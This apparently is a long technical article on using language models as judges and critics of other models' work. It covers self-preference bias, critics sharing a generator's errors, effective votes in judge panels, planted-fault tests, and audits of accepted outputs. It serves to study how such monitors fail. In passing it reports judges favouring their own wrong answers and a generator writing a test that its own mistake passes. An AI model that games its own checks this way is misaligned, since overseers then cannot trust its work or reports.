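A judge that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where an answer key or a test can show which answer is right. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. On MATH-500, when only one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, compared with 73% on the factual questions.

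These percentages can't show whether the judge chose its own wrong answers because it agreed with them or because their wording was familiar, since it had both reached and written those answers. They also don't show how often the judge would have chosen wrong answers to the same questions from another source.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added that comparison. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than another model's, replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model, and asked the judge to choose again. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62% of being the better choice. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only 19 of the 62 points depended on who wrote the answer. Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern,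 giving its own wrong answers 19% and other models' about 31%.

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after subtracting this baseline, and about half of the experiments lost statistical significance. That average is a poor guide to individual judges because it is lowered by judges that preferred other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, kept nearly a third of its original score on the general-knowledge questions. Removing the judge's own siblings from the comparison group barely changed the results. If judges strongly favoured their siblings' wrong answers, removing the siblings should have increased the measured self-preference, so this is some evidence against a large same-family effect in these models.

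Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Zhi-Yuan Chen, Hao Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the standard. Its DBG score is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to its own answers, minus the share that the panel awards to them. Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B and the panel awarded it 54.5%, a DBG score of −2.2 points, so by this measure it did not favor its own answers.

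The DBG score fell from 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were more biased, but they counted only cases where the judge was wrong. A strong model can consistently favor its own answer in the few cases where it is wrong and still have a low score over all questions. The panel is also an imperfect standard, since it agreed with people on only 74 of 100 comparisons. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) instead compares the judge's choices across several reference models to avoid needing human labels.

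### Crossing errors with styles

A more direct test is to rewrite each generator's wrong solutions in the other generator's style, so that the critic sees every combination of error and style. Suppose two critics, one from family A and one from family B, have these false acceptance rates:

| | Critic A, text in A's style | Critic A, text in B's style | Critic B, text in A's style | Critic B, text in B's style |
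|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by generator A | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Errors by generator B | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Critic A accepts an incorrect solution 6 points more often when it is written in A's style than in B's, whichever generator made the error. It accepts generator A's errors 5 points more often than generator B's, whatever the style. Critic A therefore accepts A's errors in A's style 11 points more often than B's errors in B's style, with style accounting for 6 of those points and content for 5.

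With only critic A, those 6 points could mean that A's style is more persuasive to every critic, and the 5 points could mean that A's errors are subtler. Critic B helps separate these explanations from a same-family effect, as in the earlier two-by-two design. A's style raises critic A's acceptance by 6 points and lowers critic B's by 2. Half the difference between these changes, 4 points, is the extra acceptance a critic gives to its own family's style. A's errors raise critic A's acceptance by 5 points and critic B's by 1, so the extra acceptance a critic gives to its own family's errors is 2 points. In this example, most of the same-family effect comes from style, and rewriting the text would remove that part.

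Detecting critic A's 6-point style effect would take about 540 wrong solutions from each generator if the verdicts on the two versions of a solution were uncorrelated, or about 270 if their correlation were 0.5.

The weak point of this test is the rewriting. A model that restates a wrong solution may notice the mistake and fix it, or it may add a new one. Suppose style has no effect and the critic accepts 50% of wrong solutions and 90% of right ones. If rewriting repairs 5% of the wrong solutions and nobody notices, measured acceptance rises to 52%. If rewriting adds an obvious new error to 10% of them, and the critic accepts only a tenth of those, acceptance falls to 46% and the experimenter would report a 4-point style effect that doesn't exist.

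To reduce this risk, a model from a third family should do all the rewriting, including of solutions that stay in their original style, so that every version goes through the same process. Someone who doesn't know the source should then check that the first mistaken step is still there and that the rewrite added no new mistakes. Comparing final answers isn't enough, because a rewriter can repair the reasoning and copy the old answer. Correct solutions should go through the same process, to show whether the new style also changes the true acceptance rate.

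Automatic grading could also make a change in punctuation look like a change in correctness. *Checking the Checkers* reports that four configurations of rule-based answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all of which were equivalent to the originals.

### What rewriting experiments have found

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, came close to this test. The models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a reason for each choice. Rewriting the reason couldn't change whether the chosen option was right, which avoids much of the grading problem. Mahbub and Feng replaced two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms and looked at cases where that answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

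This small change made judges choose the right answer more often. Mistral-Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. The same edits had much less effect when the judge was comparing two other models' answers. Thirty human annotators also saw no difference in quality between the original and edited versions, so the judges weren't just reacting to worse writing.

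Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition. Recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63 across the difficult cases. But Mistral-Small correctly identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time before the edits and 7.1% after. That drop seems too small to explain an improvement of almost 7 points. Less familiar wording could weaken a judge's preference for its own answers even if it can't identify them.

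In the next experiment, the judge rewrote the rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference increased, though it should have nearly disappeared if style were the whole cause. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge chooses the one it agrees with. The judge may also have weakened the rival's argument while paraphrasing it, since the judge had rejected its conclusion.

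They then swapped the explanations, pairing the judge's original wrong answer with the rival's reasoning and the rival's right answer with the judge's reasoning. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the right answer. This suggests that the text of an explanation can influence a judge more than the judge's own earlier conclusion. But strong models also tend to write better explanations, so the judges may have responded to quality as well as familiarity.

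The code experiment had the best check that restyling preserved content. Another model restyled wrong programs by two Llama models, and the researchers kept only the versions whose output matched the original on every supplied test, which excluded 2%. When these programs were paired with ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.3-70B chose the right program 22.7% of the time before restyling and 54.5% after. Those percentages are consistent with a sample of only 22 pairs, with 5 right choices before and 12 after. When the other program was by GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 39% to 50%, while Llama-3.1-70B's stayed at 37.2%. The effect of style apparently ranges from large to almost none, depending on the judge.

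Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in an "attractive" or "humorous" style. In the attractive style, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. In the humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. With 500 questions and a panel that often disagrees with people, changes of 2 or 3 points are hard to tell from noise, but the fall for Llama-3.1-8B is large. In the preference-leakage experiments, removing a teacher's style also reduced the bias without eliminating it.

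### Why embedding distance can't stand in for different errors

To check that rewriting had kept the content, Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues plotted text embeddings of the answers. The original and rewritten answers overlapped on the plot, which suggests that they were about the same subjects but doesn't show that rewriting preserved the errors. A solution that ends in 12 and one that ends in 21 may otherwise be almost identical, so an embedding model will probably place them close together even if only one is right.

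Conversely, two solutions can contain the same error but read differently. One model can make a sign error in an equation and another can make the same error in a paragraph of prose. The solutions may have very different embeddings, but a critic that shares the misunderstanding would accept both. The embedding similarity that Lu and colleagues measured therefore reflects how alike two solutions read, and it can't show whether two models fail independently. To test that, one has to identify each error and count how often both models make it.

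### Comparing the verdict with the critic's own answer

A cheaper test doesn't need any rewriting. The critic first solves each question in a separate conversation, without seeing the generator's answer. The experimenter then sorts the generator's wrong outputs by what the critic answered, and calculates the false acceptance rate in each group. Here is an invented example in which two critics each judge the same 200 wrong outputs by generator A:

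| The critic's own answer | Critic A: outputs | Critic A: accepted | Critic B: outputs | Critic B: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer | 80 | 68 (85%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| A different wrong answer | 40 | 18 (45%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| The right answer | 80 | 16 (20%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Total | 200 | 102 (51%) | 200 | 70 (35%) |

Switching to critic B lowers false acceptance by 16 points. If critic B kept its own answers but had critic A's acceptance rate in each group, it would accept 85 outputs, or 42.5%. So 8.5 of the 16 points come from critic B making different mistakes when it solves the questions. The other 7.5 come from its lower acceptance rates within the groups, which could reflect less familiar text or a generally stricter critic. Changing the acceptance rates first and the groups second gives a slightly different split, 9 points and 7.

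The bottom group is the most useful for detecting a bias towards familiar text. If the critic can reach the right answer alone but accepts a wrong one after reading the solution, something in the solution probably misled it. That could be familiar style, a persuasive argument or a confident tone, so the experimenter needs text from other generators for comparison. If critic A accepts 20% of its own family's errors in this group and only 10% of another family's, while critic B shows no such difference, familiarity becomes a more likely explanation.

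A match in the top group doesn't prove that shared training caused the acceptance. Two unrelated models can both choose the same tempting wrong option, and a critic that gives the same wrong answer might have accepted the text for its style anyway. The critic should solve each question several times, because its answer may vary between attempts. It should do this in a separate conversation from the review, because a critic that has just written its own answer may simply compare the two, which most critics don't do in practice.

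When Jin and colleagues ran this solving step on medical images, the model usually repeated its own error. If a model checked its own answers, most of the wrong ones would therefore probably fall in the top group. When they replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset, the critic still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers it had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones. Many verdicts therefore didn't depend on the details of the image, although the similar image may sometimes have shown the same condition.

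A critic's own beliefs can also override evidence it has been told to use. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) told judges to mark answers against a reference answer, but replaced some references with conflicting ones. The judges often failed to follow a reference that contradicted what they had learned. Ignoring a false reference is sensible in ordinary use, but a judge that has learned something false could reject a correct reference in the same way, and so could a critic from another family that has learned the same mistake.

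### Planting the same error in different texts

An experimenter can keep the error constant by inserting the same false step into correct solutions from several generators and carrying it through to each final answer. If critic A accepts the error more often in text by its own family, and critic B doesn't, something about that text is the likely cause. This test can't measure how often the families naturally make the same errors, because the experimenter chose the errors. A planted error may also clash with the rest of the solution, and if it clashes more in one family's text, the comparison is unfair.

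Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran a narrower test of whether models correct a planted error less often when it appears in their own unfinished reply than when it appears in the user's message. The text, the question and the error were identical, and only the apparent author changed. This experiment is the source of the 64.5% failure rate that Brilliant cites. The figure is one minus the ratio of the two success rates, so a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after an error in the user's message would do so 28.4% of the time after the same error in its own reply.

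Neither writing style nor false belief can explain that difference, because the words and the model were the same. A separate critic normally reads the work as someone else's, so it avoids this problem even if it comes from the same model family.

Tsui also took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Planted errors can therefore make a change of apparent author look much more useful than it is on natural errors. The models may have missed most of the natural errors because they lacked the knowledge to see them, but this design can't confirm that.

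Roytburg and colleagues ran a version with natural errors. They kept only the cases in which another model had reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so the judge's belief in that answer couldn't favour either text. Three of eleven judges clearly preferred their own text: Llama-3.3-70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. Gemma-2-9B preferred the other model's text by 9.1 points, and the average across all eleven was almost zero.

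Some models, but not all, prefer their own text even when the answers are the same. The argument can contribute to this preference as well as the wording, because two models can reach the same wrong answer by different arguments and a judge may find its own more convincing. A buyer could run this comparison on existing data by replacing the judge's own text with a sibling model's.

### Sham diversity

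People often seek a second opinion from the same model by raising its temperature (which makes its word choices more random), giving it a persona such as "a sceptical professor", or rewording the prompt. These changes can make its text look quite different, so the altered versions are a useful control when testing a model from another family. The experimenter has each version solve the same questions as the generator and counts how many of the generator's errors it also makes.

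Suppose the generator gets 200 questions wrong. On those questions, the same model gets 150 wrong in a fresh run, 148 with a persona and 140 at a higher temperature, while a model from another family gets 110 wrong. The persona changes the writing style but barely reduces the errors. Compared with the fresh run, switching to the other family reduces the errors by 40, and raising the temperature reduces them by 10. If the persona had also reduced the number to 110, the buyer could get the same benefit without a second developer.

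Raising the temperature can lower the overlap just by adding random mistakes. If the high-temperature version now solves 10 of the questions the generator missed but fails 60 that it used to get right, it is probably a worse critic. The experimenter should therefore report each version's overall accuracy and repeat every run. Averaging repeated answers removes random slips, but the study of rough estimates described earlier found that it leaves a model's systematic errors in place.

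The test measures whether surface changes make the models fail on different questions, but not how each version behaves as a critic. A model given a sceptical persona may reject more answers without solving any more questions. Measuring critic behaviour requires giving every version the same right and wrong outputs to judge.

### Training models to share an error or a style

The cleanest way to find out what causes false acceptance is to train each possible cause into models separately. An experimenter can start with copies of one base model and teach them invented facts, such as the boiling points of imaginary chemicals. One pair of copies learns the same false values, and another pair learns different false values. A third pair learns only true values and is trained to write in the same distinctive style, while a fourth learns only true values and is trained to write in two different styles.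 One copy in each pair then answers questions, and the other checks the answers.

If shared belief matters, false acceptance should rise only on the false values the models share. If style matters, it should rise when the styles match, including on errors unrelated to the training. Pairs that share a style but have different false values would show which influence is stronger. The experimenter should randomly choose which facts are false and which pair learns them, and confirm that the style training hasn't changed the models' accuracy.

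Because the experimenter controls how the models differ, this design can show causation, which comparisons of existing families can't. But a fact learned from a few hundred training examples may be easier to override than one a model has seen on thousands of websites. Invented facts test recall, while many of a generator's mistakes are errors of reasoning. The experiment also can't measure how many false beliefs two commercial models share.

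In a related experiment, Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The resulting DBG scores were 2.1 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen. The developers' own instruction-tuned versions, which had learned from different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. The paper also reports scores of 10.5 and 2.1 from before the training. It attributes these to the same instruction-tuned models, but they probably belong to the base models. Whichever scores are used for comparison, self-preference was lower in the models trained on the same data.

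That improvement could mislead someone choosing a critic. Two models that learn from the same conversations write more alike, which gives a judge less basis for preferring its own answer. But they may also learn the same mistakes, so a pair can look less biased in preference tests while its errors become more alike. The experiment didn't measure how often the two models were wrong together.

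## Using several critics and counting how many independent votes they give

A team that can't find one critic whose errors are different enough may try a panel of several. A panel costs more, and its members may repeat each other's mistakes, so the team needs to know how much each additional critic contributes. A common measure is the panel's number of effective votes, which is the number of independent critics that would provide as much information as the panel.

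### Where the formula comes from

Score each critic's verdict on an output as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose there are *k* critics, each critic's score has variance *v*, and every pair of critics has an error correlation of phi. The variance of the *k* scores added together is *kv* for the critics themselves plus *k*(*k* − 1) × phi × *v* for the pairs. Averaging the scores divides this by *k*², so

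variance of the average = *v* × (1 + (*k* − 1) × phi)/*k*

The average of *n* independent critics' scores would have a variance of *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1) × phi)

If the correlation differs between pairs of critics, phi is the mean over all pairs. The number of effective votes falls from *k* when the critics' errors are uncorrelated to one when the critics are identical. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/phi, so at a mean correlation of 0.5 even a hundred critics give fewer than two effective votes.

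### What the number leaves out

Li, Yu and Li (2026) point out in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that the formula describes an average of errors. Most panels take a majority vote instead, and two panels with the same number of effective votes can have different majority accuracies. In the earlier example of shared difficulty, three critics each missed 60% of the hard third of the questions and none of the rest. Phi was 0.50, which gives 1.5 effective votes, and the majority was wrong on 21.6% of the questions. Suppose instead that three critics, each also wrong 20% of the time, all give the same verdict on a random half of the questions and err independently on the other half. Phi and the number of effective votes are the same as before, but the majority is wrong on 15.2% of the questions.

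The number also applies only to the questions used to measure it. In the shared-difficulty example, the critics fail independently within the hard third, so on a test made up only of hard questions, the same three critics would count as three effective votes instead of 1.5.

The formula also doesn't measure competence. Two critics with an error correlation of 0.6 have 1.25 effective votes. Adding a third critic that flips a coin lowers the mean correlation to 0.2 and raises the total to 2.14, even though the coin flips carry no information. A team that chose critics only to maximise effective votes would tend to pick bad ones.

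### Panels of nine, 21 and 32 judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common choice among 100 people counted as the right answer. Mean phi was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes, with a plausible range of 2.07 to 2.31. That range reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of judges, so the result for another nine models could fall outside it.

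The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On three other question sets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Kohli picked the best judge using its results on the same questions, which slightly overstates its accuracy. The best judge also varied by question set, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 best on two of the other three. A team would therefore have to find the best critic for its own task before relying on one critic instead of a panel.

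Sharing a family made little difference to how correlated two judges were. The two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44, and cross-family pairs averaged 0.39. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the seven remaining judges had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average seven-judge panel, because the best judges from different developers tended to miss the same questions.

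Kohli's correlations are not adjusted for difficulty, but one test indicates how much it might matter. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar extent, which preserves the differences between easy and hard groups of questions but breaks any other link between the judges. Mean phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so those differences explain only a small part of the correlation. The rest isn't necessarily due to shared training, because questions within a group can still differ in how hard they are for models. Some of the errors are also debatable, because on 22 of the 51 questions that all nine judges missed, no answer had the support of half the people.

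*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a larger panel to check product labels for online shopping. The judges read a product description and decided whether a stated attribute, such as the colour silver, was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. Seven models from seven families each used three prompts, making 21 configurations. Their mean error correlation was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, with no adjustment for difficulty.

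Each family supplied only one model, so the 0.53 is the correlation between one model's verdicts under different prompts, not between the verdicts of two models from the same family. The figures are still useful for comparing a new prompt with a new family. Putting them into the formula gives the top and bottom rows of this table, and the middle row uses Kohli's correlation.

| Panel | Mean phi | 2 critics | 3 critics | 5 critics | 9 critics | Limit |
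|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with different prompts | 0.53 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Models from different families | 0.34 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Five critics from different families would give about 2.1 independent votes, and one model with five prompts would give about 1.6. Two critics from different families give about as many as one model with three prompts. In every row, most of the benefit comes from the first few critics. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of how to combine judges' scores, likewise found diminishing returns from about three judges onwards in a pool of 13.

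Scarinci and colleagues also found that panels of three models from different families, with one prompt each, were right 91.8% of the time on average, against 89.9% for one model with three prompts. But the best model with three prompts reached 92.9%, so a team with one very good critic could lose accuracy by adding two ordinary ones.

Unlike Kohli's panel, the full panel of 21 beat the best single configuration, 95.2% to 92.1%. Part of that lead may come from the answer key. The researchers accepted a product's original label without review whenever a majority of the panel agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of products. If both were wrong, the panel was scored as right and any judge that disagreed was scored as wrong. An expert who checked 400 of these cases overturned 3%, so the distortion is probably modest.

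The reliability of unanimous verdicts also differed between the two studies. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. In the shopping study, the expert found no errors in 100 cases where all 21 configurations agreed with the original label, although a true error rate of 1% would produce that result more than a third of the time.

The 32-judge study by Li and colleagues tested newer models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, on three of the benchmarks Kohli used. The panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, fewer than Kohli's nine judges had on the same benchmarks. By the formula, this corresponds to a mean phi between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the older panel. Same-family pairs make up less than a tenth of the pairs in either panel, so they can't explain much of the rise. This is some evidence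 that newer models' errors are more alike. However, the two panels differ in other ways, and the researchers note that uneven difficulty can also make errors cluster.

The same 32 judges look more useful for reproducing the range of people's opinions. The panel matched the proportions of people who chose each label about as well as two to four randomly chosen people did. For a critic that has to judge whether an output is right, the relevant figure is about two votes.

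Treating correlated votes as independent can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports 3.51 effective votes from a bank of ten open-weight judges. Tests found a significant difference in 79% of resampled sets of 100 answer pairs when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

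### Overlap with the generator

Effective votes measure how much the critics' errors overlap with each other, but not how many of the generator's errors the critics share. A panel can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

In this example, a generator is right 80% of the time, and three critics each accept 90% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones. The critics' verdicts are independent of each other, both among the right outputs and among the wrong ones, except in the last row, where they have a correlation of 0.5 within each group.

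| Rule for accepting an output | *t* | *f* | Accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic accepts | 0.90 | 0.60 | 85.7% |
| Two of three independent critics accept | 0.97 | 0.65 | 85.7% |
| All three independent critics accept | 0.73 | 0.22 | 93.1% |
| All three correlated critics accept | 0.81 | 0.41 | 88.9% |

A majority vote among three independent critics accepts more of the wrong outputs than a single critic does, because each critic is more likely than not to accept a wrong output. Requiring all three to accept lets fewer wrong outputs through, because the critics are independent, but it also rejects 27% of the right outputs. Replacing all three with one critic that shares fewer of the generator's errors, with *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.20, would do better than any rule in the table, giving an accepted accuracy of 94.7%.

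Kohli's judges classified sentence pairs rather than checking a generator's work, so the figure of 2.18 independent votes doesn't measure how well such a panel would catch a particular model's mistakes. A team should therefore measure each critic's false acceptance rate on the generator's real errors, and then how often the critics' verdicts on those errors agree.

### A check that helps only on close votes

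An average over all outputs can also miss a large benefit on a few of them. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven language-model judges marked 3,241 programs as right or wrong. Shu then replaced one judge, chosen at random, with the result of running about 20% of each program's tests. The panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%, even though effective votes barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57.

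The whole gain came from the 16% of programs on which the judges had split four to three, where accuracy rose by 11.2 points. The gain on the other programs was zero because replacing one vote can overturn a 4–3 result but not a larger majority. A panel that will replace only one vote can therefore run the tests only on programs with a 4–3 split and get the same verdicts.

The tests helped on the close votes because they were right on 81.7% of these programs, while the panel was right on only 62.1%. The gain isn't evidence that the tests made especially independent errors, since simulated checks with the same overall accuracy but randomly placed errors would have gained 14.6 points.

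The tests alone were 87.6% accurate and the best single judge was 87.2% accurate, both higher than any version of the panel. Shu therefore recommends saving the tests for close votes only to teams that must keep a panel for another reason, such as an audit rule. There was no need to limit test runs to save time here, since each took about 0.05 seconds, compared with 5.7 seconds for a judge's verdict.

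However, overall accuracy doesn't show how often these tests accepted incorrect programs. The tests were part of the full test suite that defined a correct program, so they never rejected a correct one, and their only mistakes were accepting incorrect ones. Since 80.4% of the programs were correct, the tests must have accepted about 63% of the incorrect ones. The panel's reported error rates imply that it accepted about 42% of the incorrect programs and 88% of the correct ones. About 90% of the programs the panel accepted were correct, compared with 87% for the tests, so the panel was the better filter despite its lower overall accuracy.

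It would make sense to reject every program that fails a test and have the critics read the rest. The true acceptance rate would stay at 88%. The false acceptance rate would be at most the panel's 42%, and about 26% if the tests and the panel missed errors independently. Shu didn't test this arrangement.

Checking only close votes would also miss most of the panel's shared errors. When at least five of the seven judges agreed, the panel still accepted 39% of the wrong programs, and these account for more than three-quarters of its false acceptances. *JuryProbe* (2026), which studies judges that miss the same false factual claims, instead estimates when agreement is likely to be misleading and checks those acceptances against sources.

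### Choosing what to add

The most direct way to choose an addition is to count how many of the generator's wrong outputs that the current critic accepts each option would reject. In an invented example, the current critic accepts 720 right outputs and 80 wrong ones out of 1,000, an accepted accuracy of 90.0%. The team tries three additions, each of which can reject outputs that the critic has accepted.

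| Added check | Wrong outputs it catches, of 80 | Right outputs it rejects, of 720 | New accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same critic with another prompt | 12 | 30 | 91.0% |
| A critic from another family | 30 | 50 | 93.1% |
| Running tests | 40 | 5 | 94.7% |

Here the team should add the tests first and then repeat the count on the 40 wrong outputs that remain. The critic from another family may catch many of those, or it may mostly catch errors that the tests have already removed. The team should do the counts on one sample and measure the final accuracy on another, because the best of several options usually looks better than it is on the sample used to choose it.

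Adding a critic from another family is worthwhile if it catches errors that the others accept without rejecting too much correct work, so it must be reasonably capable as well as different. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points (plausible range 0.1 to 2.6), and six of the nine possible removals raised it at least slightly.

If two critics mostly accept the same errors, replacing one of them is better than adding a third. In their 32-judge study, Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points in every case, even though the new members ranked 15th or lower for accuracy and those they replaced ranked in the top six. The gains may shrink on new questions, because the researchers chose the panels from thousands of candidates and measured their accuracy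 on the same questions they used to choose them.

Swapping in a model from a different family may not help. In the same study, nine-judge panels with at most one model per developer were hardly more diverse than random panels. Their median score on the study's diversity measure was the same on one task and about 2% higher on the other two.

Once the team has labelled data, weighting the critics takes almost no extra work, but it rarely helps much. In Kohli's main test, weights based on accuracy raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.2 points, and they left it unchanged on the other three question sets. Weights that also took account of error correlations raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on one set but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on another. In the three-judge panel that Kuai and colleagues reweighted, accuracy weights accounted for nearly all of the gain. If one critic is clearly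 the best on held-out data, using it alone is often better.

When many wrong outputs get past every critic, the money is better spent on a different kind of evidence, such as running code, checking a calculation or looking up a source. Reweighting the existing votes can't reject an output that all the critics accept, and another language model may well accept it too, but these checks can expose an error that every model accepts. The generator shouldn't supply the checks itself, because it can write a test that its own mistake passes, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in the engineering example.

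*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a way to combine such checks with language models, which propose what to check and review the evidence. An ordinary program computes the verdict, and a crashed or unavailable check never counts in the output's favour. Few checks of this kind exist for some work, such as a strategy memo, which has no test suite. Checking the memo's facts against sources doesn't show that its argument is sound. For such work, a critic from another family may be the best addition available, provided it catches errors that the current critic accepts.

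## Measuring the gain on real work that has no answer key

A strategy memo or a code change has no answer key, but a team still has to decide which model should check it. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a GWI survey in which 81% of UK business leaders called AI an everyday tool, and some used one AI to fact-check another.

Gains measured on benchmarks may not carry over to work that has no answer key. On most benchmarks, an answer is right or wrong and the critic accepts or rejects it. A code change, a research summary or a long agent task can contain several errors at once, and a critic may find one, miss two and flag something harmless. Nobody knows how many errors there were, so we can't calculate the share the critic missed. Each comment also takes up someone's time, even if it's right.

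The team also has to decide which comments count as a rejection, and this choice can reverse a comparison between families. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra and a stronger model from Anthropic audit Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which is also an Anthropic model. Each auditor read every program eight times and marked its findings as blocking or advisory.

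| Auditor | What counts as a flag | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Blocking findings only | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Anthropic model | Blocking findings only | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic model | Any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% |

The cross-family auditor catches far more under the strict rule and far less under the loose one, so a large part of the difference comes from how severely each model grades its findings. The two models also had different sampling settings. Instructions matter too, because when Dong added one sentence telling GPT-5.6 Terra to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, the model flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs instead of 10.

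False alarms may be a bigger problem in real work than on a benchmark. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review equal numbers of correct and faulty chip-design modules. The models rejected correct modules in 325 of 1,368 verdicts and accepted faulty ones in 59 of 1,368. If 90% of modules were correct, as they might be in a working team, over two-thirds of the rejections at these rates would be false alarms.

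### Planting faults

Planting known errors in real work gives a partial answer key. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers. The errors covered four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and general problems such as contradictions) and three levels of severity. The team made three altered copies of each paper, normally with one error of each type per copy, and kept an unaltered copy to measure false alarms. Spreading the errors over three copies kept each copy closer to a real paper.

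A planted error should be definite enough that experts wouldn't argue about it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives good examples, such as an abstract that claims a 2.5× speed-up while the results still report 2.25×, or a method that used separate training and test data but now uses the same data for both.

The planted errors should be of several types, because different checks catch different ones. In another of Dong's experiments, a program that traced reported numbers to their sources flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their own files, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

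Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Mahmud tested this on 42 chip designs, each with one real bug from a language model and one planted bug that changed a single operation. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible detail, while a model's own bug is part of code that looks right throughout.

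Planted faults such as a swapped operator have a serious weakness when comparing families, because they aren't mistakes that the generator and its sibling both learned in training. The generator's own past errors are a better source. The team can collect errors that experts or users found and plant them in later work of the same kind.

If a model plants the faults, it should come from a different family than either critic. Zubeldia and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to plant errors in one set of papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the other, and they tested Claude and Gemini reviewers on both sets.

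Someone also has to check the test material. Mahmud found and removed six supposedly faulty modules that worked the same as the correct versions. They had accounted for half of the apparent missed bugs. Some of Dong's supposedly clean items had real defects, so some apparent false alarms were correct.

### Auditing accepted outputs

The critic's comments don't reveal errors that both the generator and the critic miss. To find these errors, the team has to have experts check a random sample of accepted outputs, preferably without seeing the critic's comments. If the experts checked only outputs that looked suspicious, they would miss errors in outputs that looked correct.

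Suppose experts find errors in 6 of 200 accepted outputs, or 3%. The exact 95% interval for the true rate is 1.1% to 6.4%. Even if they found no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%.

A formula in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) connects this rate to the critic's false acceptance rate *f*. In the notation used here, it is

error rate among accepted outputs = (1 − *a*) × *f* / share of outputs accepted

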